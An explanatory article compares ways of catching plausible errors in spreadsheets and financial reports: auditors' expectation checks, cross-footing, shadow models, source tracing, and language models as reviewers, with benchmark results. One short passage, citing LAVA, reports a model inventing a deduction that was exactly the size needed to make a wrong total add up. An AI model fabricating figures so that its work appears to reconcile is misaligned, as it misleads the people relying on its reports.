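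| | Hours of reading | Errors left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | 2.8 | 94% |
| One reader, finding 63% | 11 | 1.1 | 65% |
| Team of three, finding 83% | 32 | 0.5 | 38% |

After most of a week's work, the workbook would still have more than a one in three chance of containing an error. Panko concedes that group inspection is "exhausting and expensive" and catches only about 80% of errors. Elsewhere he calls it painfully unpleasant and doubts that people who build spreadsheets as a small part of their job will willingly do it.

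Panko's main reply is that software companies had the same problem and chose to devote a large share of their resources to testing. In a study of 84 software projects, testing took 27% to 34% of all development resources, and the people involved always said this was too little. Programs typically start with errors in 2% to 5% of lines, and several rounds of testing reduce that to between 0.1% and 0.3%. Panko would like companies to spend 25% to 40% of development time on testing any important spreadsheet. When researchers asked spreadsheet developers whether they spent anything like that, they typically answered that it would be crazy.

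The comparison with software is limited, because programmers reach those low error rates by combining inspection with many other tests, including the ones Panko considers impractical for spreadsheets. Even within software, *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) found universal agreement that inspection works but uncertainty about whether it is worth the money.

Panko argues against saving time by reading only the risky formulas, because a spreadsheet probably has dozens of ordinary formulas for every obviously dangerous one, so the ordinary ones are likely to contain more errors in total. Skipping the inspection meeting might be a better way to save time, since his own experiment found that it added nothing to the combined lists. Whether the remaining hours are worthwhile depends on the spreadsheet. Thirty-two hours is trivial for a bank's risk model, but few medical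 practices would spend that long checking a staff rota.

### Comparing a figure with an expectation

Auditors can't read every formula or transaction in a large company, so they also use their judgement in a way that takes less work, by comparing figures with what they expect. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, divides these expectation checks into four phases: forming an expectation, identifying differences, investigating them and evaluating the results. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* gives the example of interest expense, which an auditor can estimate from how much a company borrowed and at what rates, without looking at the individual payments.

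The rule is to investigate when

|reported value − expected value| > threshold

The finance manager in the insurance example did a version of this badly, adding 3% for inflation to last year's 610,000 but nothing for the new policy. Under PCAOB standard AS 2305, an auditor who builds an expectation from last year's figures should also consider known changes. Adding the new insurance gives an expectation of

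610,000 × 1.03 + 21,000 = 649,300

The reported total of 627,000 is 22,300 below this. That exceeds the threshold of 20,000, so the auditor investigates and has a good chance of finding the missing row. The correct total of 648,000 would have been well within the threshold.

With a threshold of 30,000, the auditor accepts the wrong total. The check has worked as designed, because whoever chose the threshold decided not to pursue differences of this size. That can be sensible, since auditors want to know whether the accounts as a whole are accurate enough for investors to rely on, and a 3% error in one cost total may not matter for that purpose. It matters more to someone who needs that total to be right.

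An error larger than the threshold can also get through. Suppose the auditor goes back to a threshold of 20,000 but assumes inflation of 2% instead of 3%. The expectation falls to 643,200, the difference shrinks to 16,200, and an error of 21,000 passes that would have been caught at 3%.

More detailed expectations help. According to the PCAOB, monthly figures are generally more effective than annual ones, and comparisons by location or line of business usually work better than company-wide ones. In the insurance example, an auditor who wrote down an expectation for each type of cost would expect 21,000 for insurance and find nothing recorded.

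This is the main advantage of expectation checks over inspection. A reader checking the formulas can easily overlook a missing row, but an expectation can include it. The PCAOB also points out that comparing total salaries with the number of employees may reveal unauthorised payments that look normal individually.

### How auditors found real misstatements

Auditors trust these checks a good deal. In a thesis on the subject, Swan reports claims that they take up at least a third of audit time and that since 1982 auditors have consistently credited them with first identifying more than 40% of all errors.

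In the 1982 study, Hylas and Ashton collected 281 errors that had required changes to financial statements on 152 audits, and recorded what had first alerted the auditors to each one. Expectation checks and conversations with the client alerted them to a large share of the errors. The errors often arose because the client's staff were inexperienced, didn't know enough accounting, or had recorded something in the wrong period.

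In *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, Messier explained why such findings mattered to audit firms. Competition for clients was forcing them to look for more efficient methods, but a new method had to be as effective as the old ones unless auditors were willing to accept more risk.

Later research had similar results. It covered 368 proposed adjustments from 186 audits, all by one of the eight largest firms of the time. Auditors first found about half of the errors through methods that take fairly little work, which were asking the client, looking where there had been errors the year before, or comparing figures with expectations.

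These percentages are shares of the errors that auditors found, not detection rates. If auditors found 100 errors, 40 of them through expectation checks, and missed another 100, the checks caught 20% of all the errors, not 40%. Caster, Massey and Wright note in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that earlier studies focused mainly on errors that auditors had detected, and assumed that these were representative. Plausible errors are the most likely to break that assumption, because an expectation check doesn't flag a figure close to what the auditor expected.

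The order of work probably matters too. If auditors compare figures with expectations before they examine individual transactions, the comparison is credited with finding errors that the later work would also have caught. The first signal only gave auditors a reason to look, and someone still had to check the records to establish the right figure.

Simulations avoid the problem of not knowing the total number of errors, because the researcher creates them. Law and Willett, in *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, ran expectation checks on artificial data containing two types of error. The checks did worse when the data were noisier, but modelling the underlying business in more detail seemed to offset some of the loss. This fits the insurance example, where the auditor's success depended on knowing about one new contract.

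### What the US standard asks of auditors

Under AS 2305, the auditor has to choose the threshold, mainly by considering how large an error would matter to users of the accounts, and has to allow for several small errors adding up to a large one. When a difference exceeds the threshold, the auditor may ask management about it, but should ordinarily find other evidence to support the answer, because a good explanation for a wrong number is easy to invent.

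In June 2024 the regulator proposed a stricter replacement, described in PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, that would have stopped auditors from basing an expectation on the figure they were checking or on information derived from it. Such an expectation tends to agree with the reported figure whether or not the figure is right. The proposal also capped the threshold at tolerable misstatement, roughly the most error an auditor will accept in an account. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an industry body, supported modernising the standard in its *Comment Letter* (2024) but asked the regulator to remove the cap.

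The regulator appears to have dropped the proposal when its leadership changed. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (May 2026) reported that the new leaders had dropped nearly all pending rule-writing projects. The agenda in PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, which runs to November 2026, has no project on expectation checks. Auditors therefore still work under a standard that the regulator took over from the AICPA in 2003.

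Even under that older text, expectation checks alone are unlikely to provide sufficient evidence where the risk of a serious misstatement is significant, and the auditor has to examine individual items as well. The checks are poorly suited to detecting fraud because managers who can override a company's controls can also adjust the figures until the usual relationships hold.

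## The view that figures should be recomputed, cross-footed and traced

An expectation check fails when the estimate happens to be close to the wrong number, as the finance manager's was in the insurance example. Adding up the six cost rows would have exposed the error whatever the manager expected. People who favour computed checks want to check as many figures as possible by calculation or exact comparison, so that less depends on what looks right.

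The main reason for recomputing figures, given in O'Beirne's *Checks and Controls in Spreadsheets* (2009), is that people who rely on expectations may get the answer they expect instead of the correct one. The fact that a figure raises no questions is not evidence that it is right. A computed check works whether or not the figure looks odd. It also works as well on the thousandth row as on the first, whereas readers get tired and stop before they have found every error. Once built into a spreadsheet, the check runs again after every change.

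A computed check shows only that two figures agree, so it passes if both contain the same mistake. The value of recomputation, cross-footing or tracing therefore depends on which figures the reviewer compares.

### Recomputing formula by formula

A reviewer can easily recompute a printed figure from its printed inputs. In a live spreadsheet, though, Excel has already done the arithmetic, so a reviewer who repeats a formula as written learns almost nothing. To test the formula, the reviewer has to work out the result from the contract, tax rule or description behind it, without copying the builder's formula.

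*A Typical Model Audit Approach* (Croll, 2007) describes how firms in the City of London do something close to this for the models behind large deals. Reviewers, mostly graduates with an accounting qualification or studying for one, receive the model a few days before the deal closes and go through every formula with the help of checking software. A model typically has 1,000 to 10,000 unique formulas, sometimes more, and the work takes from 25 hours to many hundreds. A second review then tests the model as a whole, for instance whether the balance sheet balances and whether any asset has depreciated below zero. If the developer changes anything at that stage, the reviewers go through the formulas again.

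Much of this is inspection, supplemented by computed checks. Croll says reviewers routinely find serious errors but gives no figures for how many they find or miss.

### Building a shadow model

Three auditors at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam wanted to avoid most of the reading. Ettema, Janssen and de Swart (2008), in *Spreadsheet assurance by "control around" is a viable alternative*, contrast the usual "control through", where auditors go through every formula, with "control around", where they compare what goes into the spreadsheet with what comes out. The method has four steps:

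1. Rebuild. The auditors write the calculation again in a modelling language, a kind of programming language in which one formula can cover every year or region at once. They work from the spreadsheet, its documentation and conversations with its users, and reuse standard formulas they have already tested. They can start with the most important outputs and a small part of the data, such as one country in one year.
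2. Run test scenarios. They put the same inputs into the spreadsheet and the shadow model. The scenarios might include the normal values, changes to one input at a time, changes to several at once, and random values within a possible range.
3. Compare outputs. They set the main results of the two models side by side for each scenario.
4. Investigate differences. They examine the intermediate calculations only where the results differ.

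The second step can expose errors that have no effect yet. Suppose a formula should use the tax rate on profits but points to the sales tax rate, and both are 20%. With the normal inputs, the spreadsheet and the shadow model agree. When the auditors raise the profits tax to 25% and leave the sales tax alone, they disagree. Powell, Lawson and Baker found many errors of this kind in working spreadsheets. But if a formula goes wrong only in a year when the company makes a loss, and no scenario includes a loss, the two models will agree throughout.

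The auditors' main argument is that recomputing takes less time than reading every formula. A moderately sized spreadsheet has 500 to 1,500 distinct formulas, and an experienced auditor needs about three minutes for each, so reading them all takes 25 to 75 hours. Many of those formulas repeat the same rule. In an example adapted from a client's case, a company is deciding whether to build a data network, and its spreadsheet has a separate sheet for each of 20 years. An auditor would have to read at least 23 distinct formulas to check the project's value, while the shadow model needs only three.

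Ettema and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that each relationship takes twice as much work to audit in a shadow model as a single formula does in the spreadsheet, because someone has to copy the data across. Auditing three formulas in the shadow model then takes as much work as auditing six in the spreadsheet, which is still far fewer than 23. But if a rule appears only once in the spreadsheet, the shadow model doubles the work of checking it.

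The published example also shows that a shadow model can be wrong. Its cash flow formula multiplies the traffic on a route by the gross margin on that route, but doesn't add up the results across routes. The auditors list the price per byte as an input but don't use it in any of the three formulas, which is correct only if the gross margin is already an amount of money per byte. These may be slips in a simplified illustration, and comparing the model with the client's spreadsheet would probably have revealed them. But a difference between two models shows only that at least one is wrong, so someone still has to determine where the error is.

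*Mitigating Spreadsheet Model Risk with Python Open Source Infrastructure* (2018) demonstrates one way to do that, using a shadow model of the spreadsheet written in Python. After confirming that the two versions agreed, the developer planted a common modelling error in the spreadsheet, which made the comparison of operating earnings fail. The user then works backwards through the main stages of the calculation, comparing the two versions at each one, to narrow down where they begin to differ. The demonstration used only one planted error, so it is little evidence of how often the procedure succeeds.

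Ettema and colleagues also don't report how many errors "control around" found in real audits, or what share of a known set it would find. Its detection rate therefore can't be compared with the rate of about 60% measured for individual readers doing inspection. A high rate seems likely for mistakes that affect a main output, as long as the auditors didn't carry the same misunderstanding into the shadow model.

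### Recomputing with a language model

Building a second model takes skilled work, and language models can now do some of it by writing a short program for a computer to run. Having the computer do the calculation matters, because a language model that answers directly produces digits the same way it produces words, and its answer can look right but be wrong.

In *FinVeriQA* (2026), Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, got only 29% of a set of financial calculations right. For example, it calculated a 6.83% rise in revenue when revenue had fallen 9.44%, from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, and a gross margin of 23.93% when the correct figure was 42.63%. A reader who didn't know the company would have no reason to doubt either result. A newer small model, Ministral 3 8B, got 72% right, but whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign. Python got every calculation exactly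 right in a tiny fraction of the time.

The gap between reasoning in words and writing code widens as calculations get longer. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares versions of a model trained to solve arithmetic problems either in words or by writing a Python program. As problems went from two operations to six, the accuracy of the version that reasoned in words fell from 69% to 11%, while the version that wrote Python stayed at 86% or above.

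Two models can also split the job. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 worked out how to solve financial problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the reasoning into Python, ignoring any numbers DeepSeek-R1 had calculated. This corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors and brought accuracy to 87.8%. Most of the remaining wrong answers had causes other than arithmetic.

In *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for 14 standard measures, such as return on equity, using 95 annual reports from 19 Chinese liquor companies. In their method, the model first lists the figures and formulas it needs, then writes Python to do the calculation. If the program crashes or returns an unusable result, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three times.

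For measures that combine figures from two statements, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-oss-120B from 42.1% to 59.8%. About four in ten answers were still wrong even though Python had done the arithmetic, so the model must have misread a figure, picked the wrong one or used the wrong formula. The retries help little with such mistakes. Return on equity, for example, needs the average of equity at the start and end of the year, but a program that uses only the closing figure still runs and returns a believable percentage.

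Code gave no advantage when the model only had to copy an answer printed in the report. Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller models, dropped from 92.6% to 68.4% with code, perhaps because writing a program gave it more chances to go wrong.

A reviewer wants a model to test an existing figure, which is slightly different from answering a question. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) had models write statements about a table, such as that everyone with a body mass index above 30 is over 40, and then write a Python test for each statement. When writing the tests, the models saw the column headings but not the values, so they couldn't tailor the tests to the data. The best model's tests agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. But the tables were easy ones, tidier than most company accounts, because GPT-5.5 had made them up with 15 rows and clear headings.

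### Cross-footing a table

Cross-footing needs no second model, because it uses the fact that a table can be added up in two directions. If x_ij is the entry in row i and column j, then

row total R_i = Σ_j x_ij

column total C_j = Σ_i x_ij

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j C_j = grand total

The sum of the row totals must equal the sum of the column totals, because both contain every entry exactly once. Here is an invented table of costs in thousands:

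| | January | February | March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 342 | 345 | 351 | 1,038 |
| Rent | 96 | 96 | 96 | 288 |
| Travel | 27 | 31 | 24 | 82 |
| Total | 465 | 472 | 471 | 1,408 |

Suppose this is a printed report, and someone changes February salaries from 345 to 354 but leaves the printed totals alone. A reviewer who adds up the salaries row gets 1,047 instead of 1,038, and the February column comes to 481 instead of 472. Every other row and column matches its printed total, so the error is very probably in the cell where the two meet. Both differences are 9, which suggests that two digits were swapped, because swapping neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9.

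The reviewer has to add up the rows and columns again. Comparing the printed row totals with the printed column totals would reveal nothing, since both still add up to 1,408.

If the table is a live spreadsheet and someone types 354 instead of 345, the salaries total becomes 1,047, the February total becomes 481, and the grand total becomes 1,417 whether the row totals or the column totals are added. The totals still agree, even though the grand total is wrong. Row totals and column totals add up to the same grand total for any inputs, so cross-footing a live spreadsheet tests the addition formulas but cannot test the inputs.

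Cross-footing can also miss an error in the formulas. The forecast with the missing insurance row could have four quarterly columns and a fifth for the year. The builder probably wrote one total formula and copied it across all five. If someone then inserts insurance below the last row, every total stops one row short, including the total for the year. The four quarterly totals add up to 627,000, which matches the total of the annual column.

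O'Beirne has a test that catches this. The reviewer adds up everything in the table, totals included, and divides by four. The result should equal the grand total, because each cost should appear four times: in its own cell, in its row total, in its column total and in the grand total. In the insurance case, the cells come to 648,000 and so do the six row totals, but the column totals come to 627,000, as does the grand total. A quarter of the sum is 637,500, which doesn't match the grand total and so reveals the error. O'Beirne also recommends starting and ending each range on a blank row, so that the formula includes any row inserted between them.

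Errors that cancel out can get past cross-footing in a printed table too. In a list with one total, two errors are enough. If someone records a travel bill of 9,000 under rent, rent is too high and travel too low by the same amount, so the total is still right. When a table has totals in both directions, it takes at least four errors, because two that cancel within a row leave two columns that don't add up to their totals. If January salaries and February travel in the table above were each 9 too high, and February salaries and January travel each 9 too low, four of the nine entries would be wrong but every row and column would still add up to its printed total.

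Independent slips would rarely produce this pattern, but one wrong decision can, for instance if a clerk swaps the departments on two invoices of the same size in different months.

Cross-footing also needs a tolerance, since Excel leaves tiny rounding differences in decimal arithmetic. O'Beirne suggests ignoring differences below 0.01, or whatever threshold suits the scale of the figures. Published accounts in whole millions need a wider tolerance, and any error smaller than the tolerance will pass the check.

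### Links between financial statements

A model with three linked statements has more totals that must agree:

assets = liabilities + equity

opening cash + net cash flow = closing cash

opening retained earnings + profit − dividends = closing retained earnings

Retained earnings are the profits a company has kept instead of paying out. Checking these equations is a good way to find changes that someone has only partly entered. If an analyst adds a new loan of 500,000 to the cash flow but forgets to add it to the liabilities, assets exceed liabilities plus equity by 500,000. If the analyst enters the loan as 550,000 in both places, the statements balance despite the error.

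*Self-Checks In Spreadsheets* (Colver, 2010) describes how Operis, a firm that builds and audits project finance models, uses such equations. A typical Operis model has about 2,500 unique formulas, and 400 of them exist only to run about 100 tests. If any test fails, a red stripe appears at the top of every sheet. Colver thinks this is most useful when someone changes a model. An analyst may add a loan carefully and still set off several warnings, because a supporting schedule no longer adds up or the tax no longer reconciles. When a fault gets past the tests, the firm's rule is to write a test that would have caught it and only then fix the fault.

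A common shortcut makes the balance sheet test useless: the builder defines equity as assets minus liabilities instead of working it out separately. The sheet then balances whatever errors it contains, because equity takes whatever value makes it balance. Colver was surprised to find American business schools teaching this. O'Beirne mentions it as a normal way to make a balance sheet balance.

Language models sometimes invent a figure to balance a sum. *LAVA* (2026), which describes a system for auditing financial documents, gives a case where the stated total didn't follow from the document's figures. The model supplied a deduction that appeared nowhere in the document and was exactly the size needed. A reviewer who only checked the addition would have approved it.

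Many professional models have few tests of this kind. Colver examined 11 models. The one from Operis and those from smaller accounting firms had one checking formula for every 3 to 14 calculation formulas, while those from large accounting firms and banks had one for every 200 to 250. Most of the tests in the models from large firms and banks checked whether the results were acceptable to lenders, for instance whether the loans would be repaid on time, and a faulty model can easily pass those.

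Colver didn't count errors in the 11 models, so the survey can't show that models with more tests were more accurate. He also concedes that people become overconfident about a model because a hundred assorted tests happen to pass.

### Correct formulas with wrong numbers

A mistyped input passes every test described so far unless the reviewer compares it with something outside the model. Results from AI systems that build spreadsheets suggest how often a spreadsheet can have correct formulas but wrong numbers.

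Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) gives an AI system a written brief and some source files and asks for a complete financial model that would take an expert at least five hours to build. When the system starts from an empty workbook, graders check separately whether the numbers match an expert's model, whether the formulas use the correct inputs, and whether the presentation follows banking conventions. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the best overall score in October 2026, passed 89% of the formula checks and 64% of the numerical ones. GPT-6 Astra passed 89% and 60%.

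Excel did the arithmetic, so addition errors can't explain the gap. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it points to the right cells, but its value is still wrong if one of those cells is wrong. That cell could hold a figure miscopied from a source file or the result of a faulty earlier formula, and the published scores don't separate the two. As a rough illustration, if a result depends on four steps and each independently has an 89% chance of being right, all four are right 63% of the time (0.89⁴), so faulty earlier formulas could account for the whole gap.

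The scores by type of task fit this explanation. Nearly all the systems did worst on valuations and buyout models, where each step feeds the next, and best on summaries of data, where a mistake stays in one place. A reviewer who looked at one formula at a time would approve most of the formulas, even though more than a third of the numerical checks in these workbooks fail. The reviewer has to trace figures back through the earlier cells to the inputs, and then compare the inputs with their source files.

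### Tracing a figure to its source

In the audits that Croll describes, reviewers trace the constants in a model back to the original documents, and also trace the documents forward to the model. The first check catches the mistyped salary bill, and the second catches omissions such as the insurance contract, which has no row in the forecast.

The main argument for expert judgement is that an expert who knows the business can notice a missing cost. The best answer from supporters of computed checks is that a clerk can also notice it by ticking off the full set of contracts. However, deciding which documents belong in that set takes some knowledge of the business.

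A match with the source proves only that someone copied the figure correctly. The payroll record may be wrong, or it may be last year's. The reviewer also has to compare more than the number, because a matching amount might belong to the wrong department, or be in dollars but entered in the model as pounds.

Companies that file accounts with the US regulator, the SEC, have to attach much of this information to each figure. They use XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format in which a machine-readable tag records what a figure measures, its value and unit, the period it covers and the company it belongs to. The SEC introduced the requirement in 2009, starting with the largest companies, and most filings now have the tags embedded in the document that people read. A program can therefore look up a company's revenue for 2023 without interpreting a table.

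Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos tested whether XBRL tags help a language model read accounts correctly. They gave the model 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023, each as plain text, a web page (HTML) or XBRL data, and asked for 26 items, such as total assets. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) reports the overall error rates. Markelevich (2025) breaks down the results of an earlier version of the study in a summary for XBRL US, which promotes the format.

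| Error rate | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items (2026) | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Items in the main statements (2025) | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Items in the notes (2025) | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Errors of scale only (2025) | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

The tags roughly halved the errors compared with plain text. In most of the mistakes, the model misread real figures, such as by taking a number from the wrong line or missing a note that amounts were in thousands. According to Lugo, it invented figures less than 2% of the time when given the filing. A real number from the wrong line is likely to be a believable size, so a reviewer may not notice the error.

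Most of the improvement, however, seems to come from a drop in errors of scale. Between HTML and XBRL, the overall error rate fell by 6.6 percentage points, and errors of scale fell by 5.7. The two figures come from different versions of the study, so the comparison is rough. XBRL gives amounts in full, which removes the confusion between thousands and millions. But an informed reader could easily spot a figure that is a thousand times too large. The tags did less to prevent the more plausible mistakes, at least in the main statements. They did much better in the notes, where figures are harder to find.

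Another experiment suggests that finding the right figure matters more than the format it comes in. In *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, Du and Tang (2025) put 432 questions about company filings to six models and varied how the information was presented. An answer counted only if the model also cited evidence for every input it used. When a standard search tool picked passages from the HTML filing, accuracy was 47.2%. When the models received all the XBRL data for the filing, it was 94.2%. But when they received only the facts needed for the answer, accuracy was 99.5% with plain text and 99.6% with XBRL.

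So a plain note such as "payroll report, March, page 2, line 14" might help nearly as much as a formal tag, provided it leads to the right place. That is encouraging for internal budgets and forecasts, which have no XBRL tags. But both experiments tested language models answering questions, not people searching for errors, so they don't show how much people would gain from seeing the source beside each figure.

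*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that checks the numbers in scientific papers by tracing and recomputing them. Two models from different companies read the paper separately and list the numerical statements they think a program could verify, recording where each one appears. The system sets aside any statement that only one of them found. For the rest, a third model reads the quoted passage and reports the number printed there, without seeing what the first two recorded. A Python program then does the calculation without using a language model.

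The first three models are meant to ensure that the program receives the numbers printed in the paper. But if either of the first two models overlooks a statement, that statement never reaches the program. The designers therefore have one of those two models reread the whole paper to look for numerical errors that both missed and for quantities given different values in distant parts of the text.

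## The view that language models can do the reviewing

The system for checking scientific papers uses language models only to find the numbers. People with more confidence in the models would have them do the whole review. A model would read a document or workbook from start to finish, list whatever looks wrong and explain why.

Language models are appealing as reviewers because they are cheap. Reading every formula in a workbook can take a person 11 hours or more, while a model can go through them in minutes and do it again every time someone changes the workbook.

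A better argument is that models can draw on background knowledge of business. Recomputation and cross-footing test only the relationships somebody thought to test. An example document from He and colleagues gives the planned duration of a drinking-water project as 180 hours instead of 180 days. Every sum in the document could be right, and a rule that rejects impossible values would accept 180. To spot the error, a reader has to know roughly how long such projects take. GPT-4o found 90% of the planted errors in units, and 74% of its flags for this type of error were correct.

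Supporters of this view can also accept much of the case for computed checks and still argue that a model is well suited to decide which checks to run. A model can read formulas as an inspector does, compare a result with what is normal in the industry, and write a short program to add up a column.

Most published tests of models as reviewers used models from 2025 or early 2026. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

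### The black plastic paper

In 2024 Megan Liu and two colleagues published a paper in *Chemosphere* about flame retardants in black plastic household goods. They estimated that people could take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one of these chemicals from kitchen utensils, and compared this with a US safety limit of 7,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight. For an adult weighing 60 kilograms, the limit is 60 × 7,000 = 420,000 nanograms a day, but the paper gave it as 42,000.

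The missing zero made the estimated intake look like 83% of the limit instead of 8%. An intake just under a safety limit is alarming but believable, and the journal's peer reviewers missed the error. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, later noticed it, and the journal published a correction.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, then gave the paper to OpenAI's model o1 and asked it to check the maths. The model found the error straight away. So a model can catch a plausible error that expert reviewers have missed, but one paper is weak evidence of how often this happens. Mollick already knew the paper contained a mistake, and his request pointed the model to the arithmetic, whereas the peer reviewers had a whole study to judge. The case also doesn't show how many false alarms the same request would produce on sound papers. Anyone with a calculator could have found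 the error too, since the paper gave both inputs and the wrong result.

### Twelve errors in a small spreadsheet

Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, tested 20 models on a simple profit and loss spreadsheet for a computer chip factory, as part of a set of tests called FLARE. The spreadsheet had 12 planted errors, and each model got one request with no follow-up.

Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors. Six models found 10 or 11, nine found between seven and nine, and four found no more than four. The average detection rate was 67%, slightly better than the roughly 60% that people find in experiments, though those experiments used a different spreadsheet.

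The models also missed different kinds of error from people, who tend to find typing slips most easily. Thorne's more advanced models were good at finding logic errors, such as formulas that pointed to the wrong cell, but many models overlooked slips that a person would probably notice, such as a unit price of 50 that should have been 500 and the misspelt month "Decemeber". The models were inconsistent at finding omissions, such as profit formulas that left out fixed costs.

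The test has only 12 errors, and at least two are spelling mistakes rather than wrong figures. The score also counts only the errors found, so a model that flagged every cell would have got full marks.

Thorne's second test was much harder. It used a spreadsheet that Patrick O'Beirne had set as a challenge for delegates at a 2009 spreadsheet conference. The spreadsheet works out what type of triangle three side lengths make. Its formulas use names instead of cell addresses, which people also find hard to follow. Thorne gave the models the formulas, which contained four errors, and awarded one point for finding each error and one for fixing it. The best model scored three out of eight.

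No model found either of the two errors in which a formula returned the wrong side of a triangle. These errors resemble reference errors, the second most common type in the Dartmouth audit of working spreadsheets. Their results are also easy to believe, because the wrong side still has an ordinary length.

A test may also have been in a model's training data. In ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025), Thorne reports that a model could now solve a logic puzzle from his 2023 paper, but failed when he kept the logic and changed the names and setting. He concluded that his paper had probably become part of the training data. A model could score well on a published spreadsheet for the same reason.

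### Errors in financial documents

The test by He and colleagues was much larger, with 4,123 planted errors of 15 types in 973 documents, including research reports, tender announcements and prospectuses. The models read the documents as plain text. For comparison, two second-year finance students checked a random sample of 100 documents.

| Type of error | GPT-4o: detection rate | GPT-4o: precision | Students: detection rate | Students: precision |
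|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as an impossible date | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a wrong term or unit | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning, such as a contradiction or a wrong total | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the students in all three groups, but most of its flags were wrong. At the observed rates, in documents with 100 reasoning errors, GPT-4o would find 57 and raise about 145 incorrect flags, while a student would find 44 and raise eight incorrect flags.

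Some of the incorrect flags were nearly right. For example, GPT-4o flagged a phrase that measured waste incineration in "square meters per day", but got no credit because it called this a format error instead of a unit error. Other flags were wrong, as when it marked the year in a reference to a 2025 first-quarter report as an impossible date. In Panda's test, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

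Two second-year students are also a modest standard for human review. Experienced analysts might do better, although accountants in the spreadsheet experiments found only slightly more errors than students.

The results for wrong sums are the most relevant to plausible numerical errors, and they are poor. In one example, a document gives annual demand for artificial hip joints as 285,995, made up of 102,264 of one kind, 173,303 of another and 1,042 of a third. These add up to only 276,609, because the third figure should be 10,428. Such errors can be found with a calculator, but GPT-4o found only 22% of them, compared with 90% of the wrong units. Only 6% of its flags for calculation errors were right. No other model found more than 13% of these errors.

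Models also did worse on longer documents. The best F1 by any model was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, but 17% on company bylaws, 15% on listing prospectuses and 10% on bond prospectuses, which are the longest. Length may not explain all of this, since prospectuses also differ from research reports in other ways. Within a document, errors in the middle were hardest for most models.

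Splitting a long document into pieces may not solve the problem. When He and colleagues did this with five model set-ups, the average F1 for finding all types of error at once fell from 31% to 20%. Many of the planted errors were contradictions between distant passages, and a model given only one of the two passages has nothing to compare it with.

Qwen3-14B and the smaller Qwen3-8B did much worse with reasoning switched off, meaning they answered without first writing out intermediate steps. Qwen3-14B's overall F1 fell from 43% to 27%, and its detection rate for calculation errors fell from 13% to under 2%. Qwen3-8B's overall F1 fell from 40% to 17%.

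Extra training on examples of planted errors raised Qwen3-14B's F1 from 43% to 54%, above GPT-4o's 48%. However, the same process produced both the training and test errors, so the model may have learned to recognise that process's style of mistake, which would help less with the mistakes people make at work.

These scores are now old. He and colleagues tested the GPT models in May 2025, but their paper didn't appear in conference proceedings until July 2026. They also tested GPT-5, a later model, on a small English set of 56 documents with 198 errors. GPT-5 found half of the errors, and 57% of its flags were right. They didn't test GPT-4o on the English set, so the two models can't be compared directly.

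He and colleagues also excluded balance sheets and income statements because errors in these often start in the underlying data, and checking them can require a long search through past records. A model that has only the document is in the same position as an auditor who has no payroll record.

### Repairing a large workbook

A company may want a model to correct errors as well as find them. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 workbooks in which finance professionals had planted ten types of error. The workbooks averaged 21 sheets, and the largest had 99. A full repair changed an average of 657 cells, partly because one faulty formula can affect every cell that depends on it.

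The instructions didn't give the location of the errors. The models could open any sheet, see the formulas, run Python code and recalculate the workbook, with a limit of 50 steps.

A repair counted as a success only if every cell in the workbook matched the experts' version, including cells that were already correct. Claude Opus 4.6 managed this in 12 of the 100 workbooks, GPT-5.2 in 8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7. The other five, all open models from Chinese companies, were DeepSeek-V3.2 (10), GLM-5 (7), Kimi K2.5 (4), MiniMax M2.5 (4) and Qwen3.5 (3). The paper's summary describes accuracy on these tasks as "as low as 12.00%", but 12% was the highest of the eight scores. All the runs on Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *SpreadsheetBench* leaderboard date from March 2026.

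The 12% counts only perfect repairs, so it is a poor measure of how many errors Claude Opus 4.6 noticed. On average, it corrected 50% of the cells that needed changing. In one spreadsheet for a company buyout, it correctly identified three cases of double counting and fixed two. It left the third, in which two lines of the balance sheet drew on the same cells, because it treated this as a matter of interpretation. The attempt counted as a failure even though about 90% of the cells that needed changing were then right. If the task had been only to list the errors, it would have found all three.

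The results by type of error also show how much the test depends on repair. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 87% of the affected cells when a plus or minus sign was wrong, but only 27% when an average covered the wrong range, the mistake Reinhart and Rogoff made. It did worst, at 18%, on formulas that displayed an error code such as #REF!. These errors are easy to see, but repairing them may require working out what a broken reference used to point to.

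Zhu and colleagues used another AI system, Claude Code, to sort Claude Opus 4.6's failures by main cause. The two most common causes were starting to edit before looking through enough of the workbook, and making the right kind of change in the wrong cells.

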